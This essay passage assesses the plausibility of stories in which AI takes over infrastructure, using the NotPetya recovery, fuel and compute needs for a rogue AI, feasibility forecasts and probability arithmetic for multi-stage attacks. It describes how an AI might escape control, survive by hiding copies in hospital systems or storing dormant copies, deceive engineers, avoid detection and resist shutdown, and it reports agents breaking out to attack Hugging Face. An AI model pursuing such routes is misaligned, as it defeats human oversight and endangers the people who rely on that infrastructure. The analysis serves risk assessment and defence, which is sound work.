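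Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation in the wake of A.P. Moller Maersk's global cyber attack* describes an infection that reached over 60,000 PCs and Maersk's ports, offices and ships in more than 120 countries. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later gave a somewhat lower figure for PCs. He said the company had to reinstall software on 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, along with 2,500 applications, SecurityWeek reported.

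Accounts also differ on how long Maersk's recovery took. *World's Biggest Shipper Back Online After Massive Cyberattack* (Smith, 2017) reports that the company was reopening its key applications by 3 July. Snabe said the reinstallation took ten days, and thought it would normally take six months. Deloitte, which sent more than 130 people to help, says that rebuilding all of the company's technology took five weeks. These figures are compatible if they refer to different points in the same recovery.

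Supply Chain Dive reports that Maersk's staff worked almost without IT in the meantime, and that the company's volume fell by only 20%. Security Affairs gives an expected loss of $200 million to $300 million, which is a large sum, but Maersk survived.

The recovery depended on backups and some luck. Andy Greenberg's investigation for WIRED, *The Untold Story of NotPetya, the Most Devastating Cyberattack in History* (2018), describes how staff found backups, between three and seven days old, of almost all the individual servers. But they couldn't find a backup of the domain controllers, the roughly 150 servers that held a map of the network and controlled who could use what. These servers copied their data to one another, which protects the data if one server fails but does little if malware hits them all.

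Staff eventually found a copy in the Ghana office. Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018) quotes Greenberg as saying that the office's internet connection was so slow that sending several hundred gigabytes to Britain would have taken days. Nobody in the office had a British visa, so one employee flew the hard drive to Nigeria and gave it to a colleague at the airport, who took it to London.

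To stop Maersk from recovering this way, an attacker would also have had to find the copy in Ghana. So an AI that "deleted the backups" in a takeover story did something harder than it sounds, because a large organisation may not know where all its own copies are.

NotPetya followed fixed instructions and couldn't respond to the repair, but an AI could have attacked the rebuilt servers, read the engineers' messages, or phoned the courier with a false change of plan. Maersk's ten-day recovery is therefore an optimistic guide to recovery from an attack by an intelligent opponent. Maersk was also able to hire outside experts, buy equipment and put an employee on a plane, all of which would be much harder if every large company needed the same help in the same week.

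Industrial equipment can take longer to restore than office computers. According to the 2026 report, a company can restore many office machines at once from automatic backups, while engineers may have to reprogram plant equipment piece by piece. After Russia's 2022 attack on Viasat's satellite network, Viasat had to ship tens of thousands of replacement modems.

### Destroying infrastructure and living on it

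An attacker can always make recovery harder by breaking more, but this only works if the attacker doesn't need what it breaks. The hackers in the Lloyd's scenario have no further use for the generators they burn out, while an AI whose computers ran on those generators would cut off its own power. Even human attackers can hurt their own side, as when NotPetya also hit the Russian oil company Rosneft.

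Suppose an AI runs in three data centres in one region and blacks out the whole region to stop the authorities from organising against it. Batteries and diesel generators keep its computers going at first. With invented figures, let each centre draw 100 megawatts, hold enough diesel for two days, and burn a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour. Then each centre uses

100,000 kW × 0.25 litres per kWh = 25,000 litres an hour, or 600,000 litres a day.

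If a road tanker carries 30,000 litres, each centre needs 20 tankers a day from the third day, and the three together need 60. Hospitals and water companies want the same fuel. The tankers have human drivers, and the depots may have no power for their pumps. The authorities will probably decide who gets a delivery, so they could stop the AI by sending the tankers elsewhere, without having to find it or break into anything.

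Besides fuel, the data centres need cooling to keep the chips from overheating, which takes pumps and often water. The AI's copies need working networks to communicate with one another and with any equipment they have seized, but network equipment outside the data centres has its own limited backup power. When a generator fails, someone has to come and repair it.

A writer can get round this in several ways. The AI might have copies in another region, but then it needs enough computing there to carry on, and people in that region still have electricity. It might have a power station that works separately from the grid, which it would have to operate and keep supplied. Or it might need only a few hours of confusion to do something else, in which case the writer should explain what that is.

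The AI could also leave dormant copies of itself on disks. A stored copy uses no electricity and could survive a blackout of any length, but it can't do anything until repair crews restore the power and something starts it.

An AI that kills people instead of wrecking equipment leaves the machines intact but removes the workers who maintain them. *AI 2027* deals with this by having robots and automated factories in place before the AI kills people.

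An AI could also make removing it too disruptive. The 2026 report describes an agent that hides parts of itself in systems that defenders can't easily switch off, such as a hospital's. This protects the AI only while the hospital works and people depend on it. An AI that relies on this protection has a reason to keep the power on, so a story that also includes a regional blackout needs to explain how the AI would stay protected during it.

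### An attacker that has to support itself

Kill chains describe what an attacker does to a victim and leave out how the attacker keeps itself operating. That omission is reasonable for a human gang, whose members already have homes, incomes and laptops, but an AI outside human control has to secure the equivalents itself.

The 2026 report on this problem defines a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent as an AI system that can start and carry out whole hacking campaigns without human supervision. At a minimum, such an agent could match about ten experienced hackers working for several months with a budget of up to $1 million. The report gives five tasks for an agent that works without human support. The last column of this table is a judgement about how those tasks compare with the frameworks described earlier.

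| Task | What it involves | What the usual frameworks cover |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Computers that can run the AI, with networks and software | Servers used for an attack |
| Coordination | Many copies sharing knowledge and dividing the work | Sending commands to compromised machines |
| Resources | Earning, buying or stealing computing power and money | Getting what one campaign needs |
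| Avoiding detection and shutdown | Hiding, moving and keeping spare copies | Hiding and staying inside a victim's network |
| Adaptation | Better tools, more copies or further training | Developing tools for an attack |

ATT&CK comes closest to covering how an attacker keeps control after defenders respond, because it has tactics for resource development, stealth, and command and control. Of these, Lockheed Martin's kill chain includes only command and control. Neither framework covers how the attacker would keep paying for its computers.

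The report estimates that, in its cheaper case, an agent would need 50 to 200 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. Renting them at an assumed $2 per chip per hour would cost about $900,000 to $3.5 million a year. An agent could steal computing power instead, but the owner might notice and close the account. Efficiency gains could lower the cost, since the computing needed for a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of two to three each year.

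The AI's size is another difficulty. According to the report, the weights of a large downloadable model take up roughly 150 to 800 gigabytes, compared with under four megabytes for the WannaCry malware. Copying that much data takes time and may attract attention, so the report concludes that an agent would probably leave its main model outside the victim's network and send instructions to a small program inside. If a defender finds and cuts the connection between them, the attacker loses most of its intelligence inside the network, unless a smaller model is already running there.

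The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated well, but OpenAI was paying to run them, so they hadn't solved the infrastructure problem at all. They could get far through the six stages without being able to survive on their own.

People can do several of these tasks for the agent. A state that deploys such an agent can provide the chips and restart it after a shutdown. The report also considers a rogue agent that buys protection from corrupt officials or a militia in a weakly governed country, but calls this highly speculative because the agent would need diplomatic skills well beyond hacking and would have to overcome people's distrust.

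According to the report, early agents would be unlikely to sustain themselves if they escaped. They might run out of money or computing power before doing much damage. They would also have to keep pursuing the same goals, resist their developers' attempts to regain control, and disable any built-in shutdown mechanisms. It seems implausible that a rogue agent could train a more capable successor, since the report estimates that training a leading model costs $100 million to $1 billion.

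The report is much less reassuring about later agents. Once an agent has copies on computers in many countries, removing them all could be extraordinarily difficult. Large networks of hijacked machines have survived for years despite police action. In one possible outcome, the report compares rogue agents to cockroaches, a permanent nuisance that constant effort keeps in check. It also warns that agents could become hard to shut down soon after they become able to support themselves.

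Survival of this kind is different from control. An agent can survive by abandoning an account as soon as defenders find it and moving to another, but to keep control of a power station, it has to stay and defend a location that everyone knows. A story that explains why nobody can delete the AI may therefore still not explain why nobody can take back the grid.

### The estimate of 2028 to 2030

The report suggests 2028 to 2030 as a reasonable guess for when such agents become feasible, and calls its method naive. It measures ability by the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. It assumes an agent would need to handle tasks of about one working month, or 192 hours.

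The first calculation uses METR's measurements of software work. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, could handle tasks of about 6.6 hours, and the figure had been doubling roughly every seven months. The number of doublings required is

log₂(192 / 6.6) ≈ 4.9,

which takes about 34 months and gives late 2028. The second calculation uses AISI's figure for hacking tasks, 1 hour 20 minutes in about mid-2025, with a doubling time of eight months. That requires 7.2 doublings and gives the second quarter of 2030.

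Both results depend on the trend continuing and on test tasks resembling a real campaign. A 50% success rate may also be too low for steps where a single failure exposes the whole operation. At 80% reliability, GPT-5.2 could handle tasks of only 55 minutes. The tests don't measure whether an agent can stay hidden for months or manage many copies of itself, and an agent that needs every ability can't succeed until it has the last one. If the right threshold is six months of work instead of one month, the range becomes 2030 to early 2032.

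Newer results suggest an earlier date for the hacking part. By May 2026, the best AI was completing AISI's simulated corporate network in more than half of its attempts, a task that takes a human expert 20 hours. On the report's trend, AI would have reached 20-hour hacking tasks only in early 2028. Starting from 20 hours in May 2026 and keeping the same doubling time brings the 2030 estimate forward to about July 2028. This adjustment is rough because it relies on one network with no defenders, and it doesn't show that an AI could pay for its own computers.

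### Do the defenders stand still?

The defenders will also have changed by 2028. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the leading AI in *AI 2027* gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same. Even the scenario's pessimistic ending includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and he argues that a world with such medicine would also have much better defences.

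He applies this first to the biological weapons that kill nearly everyone in the race ending. Cleaner indoor air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by three, and modest improvements to immunity by 1.5. Together these would cut the spread by a factor of 18, enough to stop any existing airborne disease from spreading. Sensors that read unfamiliar genetic material could reveal an engineered disease before it had infected most people.

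Buterin makes a similar argument about hacking. A brilliant bug-finder helps attackers if only they have it, but software makers who also have one can find the flaws before they release the code. He expects defence to have a strong advantage in the long run, at least for software that people's lives depend on, and admits that this is more optimistic than the usual view among security experts. He suggests that if a hundred million superintelligent copies can't write secure code for critical systems, superintelligence may be less powerful than the scenario supposes.

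Defenders might deter an attack without being able to win outright, because an AI that already has a strong position might not attack if it faced a high chance of even partial failure. To keep defenders from recovering, the AI would have to deal with survivors who still had working computers and could turn off its power.

The usual reply is that defenders adopt new tools slowly and unevenly. The report on autonomous agents doesn't discuss Buterin, but it explains why. An attacker can use an unreliable tool and try again when it fails, while a utility that installs a faulty one may cause its own blackout. Plants often can't stop work to install updates. Banks and intelligence agencies tend to get good defences early, but small utilities, hospitals and volunteer software projects may struggle even with today's standard precautions. Attackers can use the weak organisations to reach the strong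 ones that depend on them. The report says AI may favour defenders in the long run but predicts that the dangerous period will come first.

Evidence so far supports parts of both views. Joshua Saxe, who founded the Meta team that tested AI models' hacking abilities and now runs a security company, told ChinaTalk that defenders had fixed tens of thousands of flaws with AI's help, and that attackers still relied mostly on deceiving people and on flaws that were already public. But he also said the AI companies hadn't applied known precautions, such as stronger containment and human monitoring, which would have stopped the breakout that led to Hugging Face. A rural water utility, with less money and expertise, is unlikely to adopt defences any faster.

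Buterin concedes that many of his measures would be unrealistic to deploy quickly today. But he argues that in the world of *AI 2027*, where the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors and air filters.

That answer deals well with technical ability but less well with permission. An AI that commands its own robots can build a factory without asking many people, but fitting filters everywhere requires millions of owners to agree. The answer also assumes that the second-strongest AI is on the defenders' side, whereas in the race ending the two leading AIs join forces. Buterin says that his defences work only if local forces aren't under the leading AI's control. In the race ending, the weak point is the earlier decision to put the same AIs in charge of both the economy and its defence.

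## From missing stages to an estimate of likelihood

A reader who has marked up a takeover story and written its demand statements will probably want to know how likely the story is. The codes don't measure this, because they describe the text and not how hard each stage would be to carry out. A skipped stage may be easy, as reconnaissance often is, or extremely hard, as keeping engineers away from a power switch for a month would be. A story that skips five easy stages may be more likely than one that skips a single hard stage.

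To get a probability, the reader has to estimate the chance of each stage, including the stages that the author described in full.

### The chain rule

Probability theory has an exact rule for combining such estimates. The chance that every stage succeeds is the chance of the first, times the chance of each later stage given that all the earlier ones succeeded:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5)

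The vertical bar means "given", so the figure for lateral movement is the chance that an attacker who has already entered the network and gained higher rights can then spread. That chance is usually higher than for an attacker picked at random.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a story's AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong AI passes each of the six stages 95% of the time and a weak one 45% of the time, so the average for any single stage is 70%. The chance that the AI passes all six is the average of 0.95⁶ and 0.45⁶, which is 37%. Multiplying six 70% chances together gives only 12%. That figure is too low because an AI that has passed five stages is almost certainly a strong one, so its chance of passing the sixth is about 94%.

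Real AI systems probably behave somewhat like this. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a review that draws on a workshop of 22 experts, points out that most current models of AI risk treat the steps as independent, and that this is rarely justified. An AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Estimating the link between each pair of stages is laborious, though, because six stages have 15 pairs and ten have 45.

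In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI bypasses four stages because people put it in charge. The reader should replace the figures for those stages with a single figure, the chance that people would put the AI in charge, rather than automatically counting each bypassed stage as 100%.

### Thirty-two steps in a row

The results of two versions of Claude Mythos Preview on AISI's 32-step simulated network provide real figures for estimating the chance of success at each step. If every step were equally likely to succeed, that chance would be the 32nd root of the completion rate.

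| | Earlier version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that finished | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Implied chance of passing each step | 96.3% | 98.4% |
| Chance of finishing 200 such steps | 0.05% | 4% |
| Attempts at 200 steps for an even chance of one success | About 1,300 | 17 |

Raising the success rate of each step by about two percentage points doubles the completion rate, and over 200 steps it multiplies the chance of success by about 76. The same gain cuts the failure rate per step by more than half, from 3.7% to 1.6%.

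The average number of steps completed gives a check on the assumption that every step is equally hard. With a 96.3% chance of success at each step, an attempt should complete about 18 steps on average, but AISI observed 22. The seven attempts that didn't finish must have averaged about 18 steps, compared with the 12 that the assumption predicts, so they failed later than they would if every step were equally hard.

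A very different assumption fits the results better. Suppose the 19th step stops the AI 70% of the time and the other 31 never fail. The AI would then finish the attack three times in ten and complete an average of 22 steps. A 200-step attack with only one such obstacle would succeed 30% of the time, and one with six about 0.07% of the time. The number of hard obstacles is therefore the most important thing to know about a long attack, and the number of steps is a poor guide to it.

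Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the completion rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 65% (a 95% confidence interval). If the task is extended to 200 equal steps, the range becomes about one in 20 million to 7%. Luck could also explain some of the difference between the two versions.

The 96.3% rate also depends on how much computing the testers allowed, so it applies only to one model at one budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), warns that a failed attempt may only mean that the model ran out of budget. On the 32-step network, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that each tenfold increase in computing brought a roughly constant gain, with no sign of levelling off.

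Newer models do much better, but a perfect score is also hard to extrapolate from. GPT-6.2 Astra beat the harder Zero Energy network in all 12 runs. A model with a true success rate as low as 78% could plausibly do that, and it would have only about an 8% chance of beating ten such networks in a row. With a true success rate of 99%, the chance would be 90%.

### Retries and detection

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of r attempts succeeds is

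1 − (1 − p)^r

At p = 30%, five attempts give 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

An attack is much more likely to succeed if the attacker can repeat a failed step instead of starting again from the beginning. If the attacker in the 200-step attack, with a 96.3% chance of success at each step, can repeat any failed step once, each step succeeds about 99.9% of the time and the whole attack succeeds 76% of the time instead of 0.05%. Mythos Preview's results already include whatever it retried within each attempt, so this isn't a forecast of its performance. But it shows why a story should mention what the AI loses when a step fails.

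Retries help less if the attempts fail for the same reason. An AI that gets into 30% of companies may succeed only at companies that have made a particular mistake, and a hundred attempts on a company without that mistake would achieve nothing. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on Zero Energy. But a failed attempt can leave behind progress that a later one can use. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an AI model that saved time and money by using the progress a different model had already made in a target system.

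McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with several shorter ones that used the same total computing. Splitting the computing across shorter attempts helped most with questions that a model can answer on its own, and least with tasks such as programming, where the model changes a working environment as it goes. An intrusion resembles programming in this respect, though the comparison doesn't seem to have included hacking.

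Every attempt may also alert someone. At the 2% risk per site used earlier for a grid attack, the chance of entering 50 sites unnoticed is about 36%. The odds are much worse if the 2% applies to each attempt. Suppose that an attempt succeeds 30% of the time, alerts someone 2% of the time, and otherwise fails quietly, so the attacker can try again. The chance of eventually entering one site unnoticed is then

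0.30 / (0.30 + 0.02) ≈ 94%

and the chance of doing so at all 50 sites is about 4%.

The 2% figure is invented, and real rates probably vary widely. When AISI let AI agents look for weaknesses in a test copy of its own systems, one basic commercial alerting system flagged none of their activity. Hugging Face's tools raised warnings in July, but nobody connected them in time. A useful estimate of detection has to cover both the software that produces alerts and the people who read them.

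### What the targets share

These calculations assume that the outcome at each of the 50 sites is independent of the others, like coin tosses. But real utilities buy the same products and sometimes talk to one another, and either can make the answer badly wrong.

Shared software can help the attacker. If an AI has a 90% chance of breaking into each of 50 sites independently, its chance of breaking into all of them is about 0.5%. If all 50 use the same remote-access product, and the AI either finds a flaw in it or doesn't, that chance could be as high as 90%. The same applies to detection. If the attack has a 98% chance of going unnoticed at each site independently, its chance of going unnoticed at all 50 is about 36%. If one product monitors every site, and the attack triggers it either everywhere or nowhere, that chance rises to 98%.

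Shared alerts help the defenders. If each site carries a 2% risk of discovery and the utilities keep their discoveries to themselves, the attacker loses one site in 50 on average and could make up for the loss by targeting a few extra sites. If the utilities warn one another, a single discovery may end the whole campaign, and the chance of at least one discovery across 50 sites is 64%. Shared software can then help the defenders too, because the supplier can send every customer the same fix.

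Assuming independence can make a story look too unlikely or too likely. A demand statement for many targets should list the suppliers, monitoring services and warning networks the targets share.

### Two opposite mistakes

Consider two claims:

- An AI will black out the capital next year.
- An AI will phone the power company's help desk, obtain an engineer's password and black out the capital next year.

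The longer claim can't be more likely than the shorter one, because the shorter claim is true whenever the longer one is. The longer claim may still feel more believable because it explains how the blackout happens. Judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of the events in it is called the conjunction fallacy.

Readers can easily make this mistake with a story that states all its stages. Gwern states five of the six stages and bypasses the other. Stating them makes the story easier to check, but each specific method makes it less likely to come true exactly as written. The details can still reasonably change a reader's mind about the shorter claim. Someone who had never considered the help desk might now think a blackout by any route is more likely.

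A reader can check for the conjunction fallacy by estimating how likely the bare claim is, then adding the details one at a time and re-estimating after each. The estimate should never rise. If it does, the reader has either committed the fallacy or learned something that should also raise the estimate for the bare claim.

The opposite mistake makes an event look unlikely by splitting it into stages. Yudkowsky's example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is an August 2015 forecast by Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each. After Trump passed four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

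Yudkowsky blames three habits. People estimate later stages without properly imagining a world where the earlier ones have succeeded. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can drive the estimated chance of anything towards zero.

The number of stages in a cyberattack depends partly on the framework. A reader who gives every stage of the same story an 80% chance gets 26% with six stages and under 2% with the 18 phases of the Unified Kill Chain. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that arguments that multiply stage probabilities may sound more persuasive to people who have read about the conjunction fallacy. Those readers have learned to distrust detailed stories, so they may be especially likely to give one too low a probability.

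The word "fallacy" goes too far if it suggests, as Yudkowsky nearly does, that nobody should multiply the probabilities of stages. The chain rule is correct, and the problem is the figures people put into it. One commenter on a repost of the essay complained that the label lets people dismiss an argument without finding an error in it. Someone who had taken part in a forecasting project said, in another comment quoted there, that the top forecasters used the method all the time. Silver's forecast is also only one case, and events with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

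The best way to check the estimate is to make it again with fewer stages. After estimating six stages, the reader can ask how likely an AI already inside the office network is to end up running the plant. If that answer is 40% and the probabilities of the last four stages multiply to 5%, at least one of the figures is wrong. It also helps to begin each estimate by describing what the attacker has already done: "This AI has already found a way into the control network. Can it now work out what the valves do?"

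The figure for each stage should include every way of passing it. If an AI has a 40% chance of finding a software flaw, a 50% chance of stealing a login and a 30% chance of deceiving an employee, and these are independent, its chance of getting in is 1 − (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7), or 79%. This calculation overstates the chance if the routes tend to fail together. Ten independent routes with a 20% chance each would give 89%, but the true figure is lower if all ten depend on the same administrator being careless.

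### Does AI help at every stage add up to an attack?

Dubber and Lazar make a simpler argument that doesn't use probabilities. They go through Lockheed Martin's seven stages and name AI tools that can help with each. They argue that a fully automated attack is technically feasible because current AI supports every stage.

They make an exception for the actions on objectives stage, which they call the weakest link. An AI would have to decide for itself what to do inside a messy real network. In 2025 they thought a reliable system for this was possible but had not yet been built. They conclude that the remaining problem is joining the tools together, which they consider a much smaller step than building a superintelligence.

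Their evidence is uneven because some of it concerns tools that act by themselves and some concerns people taking advice from an AI. For exploitation, they cite Chinese and Iranian hackers who asked Google's Gemini how to gain higher privileges and spread, then used the answers in live intrusions. This shows that a person with an AI can complete the stage, but a fully automated attack needs an AI that can complete it alone.

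The inference is weak even if an AI can do each stage in isolation. Seven tools that each independently work 70% of the time would complete the chain about 8% of the time. Each tool must also start from whatever the previous one left behind, which may be a half-working login or a false report of success. Irregular, a company that measures AI models' hacking abilities, based its *CyScenarioBench* tests on the observation that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to sequence them or recover from their own errors.

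AISI's results from the spring of 2026 also suggest that models complete separate tasks more reliably than a chain of steps. Mythos Preview solved all six of the single hacking tasks that AISI estimated would take an expert eight hours or more, and it did so every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time under the same limit on computing. Yet both models often failed to finish the 32-step network. The single tasks aren't steps of that network, so the comparison is loose.

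Later events have supported the conclusion better than the argument did. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* reports that models can now chain tasks into full operations. It also mentions a swarm of agents that kept up an intrusion for several days, which fits the attack on Hugging Face. Joining the stages was a real obstacle, but AI developers largely overcame it within about a year, at least for attacks on a single company.

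The argument is still a poor way to judge a new story. Evidence that an AI can enter an office, operate a controller and delete backups doesn't show how likely it is to do all three at the same utility, let alone at 50 utilities in the same week. A reader needs tests of the whole sequence to estimate that. Guru and colleagues found with GTG-1002 that a list of techniques can miss what makes an attacker dangerous.

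### A model that puts numbers on the stages

Researchers have tried to make this kind of estimate properly for attacks by people who use AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* covers nine types of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by leading states. For each, it multiplies together the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.

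The researchers use the chain rule to calculate an attack's chance of success, with ATT&CK tactics as the stages. They include a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the attack. They first estimate each figure for a world where attackers get no real help from AI, then ask experts how it would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular task from one of two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. Tying several stages to the same AI ability captures some of the dependence that would be missed by multiplying the probabilities as if the stages were independent.

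The published example is a ransomware gang of about ten people that attacks small and medium-sized companies through flawed web applications. These are the most likely values without AI, with the range the researchers considered plausible.

| Stage | Most likely | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 100% | None given |
| Resource development | 100% | None given |
| Initial access | 60% | 25–90% |
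| Execution | 50% | 20–90% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 25–90% |
| Discovery | 85% | 70–95% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collection | 90% | 75–95% |
| Command and control | 90% | 80–100% |
| Exfiltration | 85% | 70–90% |
| Impact: encrypting the data | 80% | 60–90% |
| Impact: extortion | 30% | 15–50% |

Multiplying the most likely values gives about a 6% chance that an attack gets as far as encrypting the data and a 2% chance that the extortion also works. Ten such gangs making 200 attempts each per year would still succeed at extortion nearly 40 times. A gang can make a living at a 2% success rate because it can move on to another company, but an AI that needs one particular power station can't switch targets.

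The width of the ranges matters more than the product. For the stages up to the encryption, multiplying the low ends gives about 0.1%, and multiplying the high ends gives 43%. The figures are unlikely to all fall at the same end of their ranges unless the researchers misjudged them all in the same direction. Execution, which means getting malicious code to run, has the widest range, so better evidence about it would narrow the overall estimate most.

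Reconnaissance and resource development are set at 100% because a gang that finds no vulnerable company, or can't obtain the tools, never starts an attack. Those failures reduce the number of attempts per year in the model, while the quality of the preparation affects the chances of the later stages. The 60% for initial access also assumes that the gang has already found a company with a flawed application. This reasoning doesn't apply to most takeover stories. An AI that must seize a particular utility can't choose an easier victim, so a reader should estimate these stages instead of copying the 100%.

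The researchers based the figures in the table on published data and past cases, and one expert reviewed them. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached then estimated the effect of AI. Each gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. For the other eight types of attack, the researchers had an AI model play five invented experts. On the ransomware example, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also expected a much larger rise in total risk.

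In seven of the nine types of attack, the AI of late 2025 increased the estimated risk. One exception was espionage by leading states, which the simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder. That looks doubtful, since GTG-1002 used Claude for state espionage that September. The best AI at the time completed 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, so the estimates for current AI are out of date. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

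### An attacker that nobody directs

The model has more serious limits when no person is behind the attack. It starts from the number of attackers and how often they strike, and there are almost no past cases of AI systems attacking on their own. The researchers note that both figures start at zero for an attack that doesn't happen today. That makes any particular figure for a world with AI hard to justify, and they say that entirely new kinds of AI threat would need a different approach.

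The model also treats each stage as either a success or a failure, so a successful break-in that leaves traces counts the same as one that leaves none. It doesn't include new defences that people might adopt in response to AI. Both omissions matter more in a takeover than in a robbery, because the AI has to hold what it has taken while people try to get it back. The ransomware example has no persistence stage, since a gang can often finish before it needs lasting access.

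Jackson and colleagues found similar problems across the field. Existing frameworks for cyber risk were built around human attackers and don't allow for an AI acting by itself. They also say that loss of control has no equivalent of ATT&CK. Researchers have begun to draft matrices for rogue AI, but these are based on far fewer real cases than ATT&CK is. No one can test a model of catastrophe against past catastrophes of the same kind, either.

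The direction of the error is also unclear. A model that covers only the attacks its makers thought of may miss most of the danger, so workshop participants suggested treating many current estimates as lower bounds. That reasoning applies to the total risk from AI, but an estimate for one story can easily be too high, for instance if the reader has overlooked an obstacle or assumed that the AI gets unlimited retries.

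Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions and comparing them. Two models may give very different estimates of the expected damage but still show that the same defence would reduce it most. A reader of takeover stories can do the same on a small scale by calculating the chance first with independent targets and then with shared software, or with and without retries. If the answer moves from 0.5% to 90%, as it did for the 50 sites, reporting both figures and the assumption that causes the difference is better than reporting an average.
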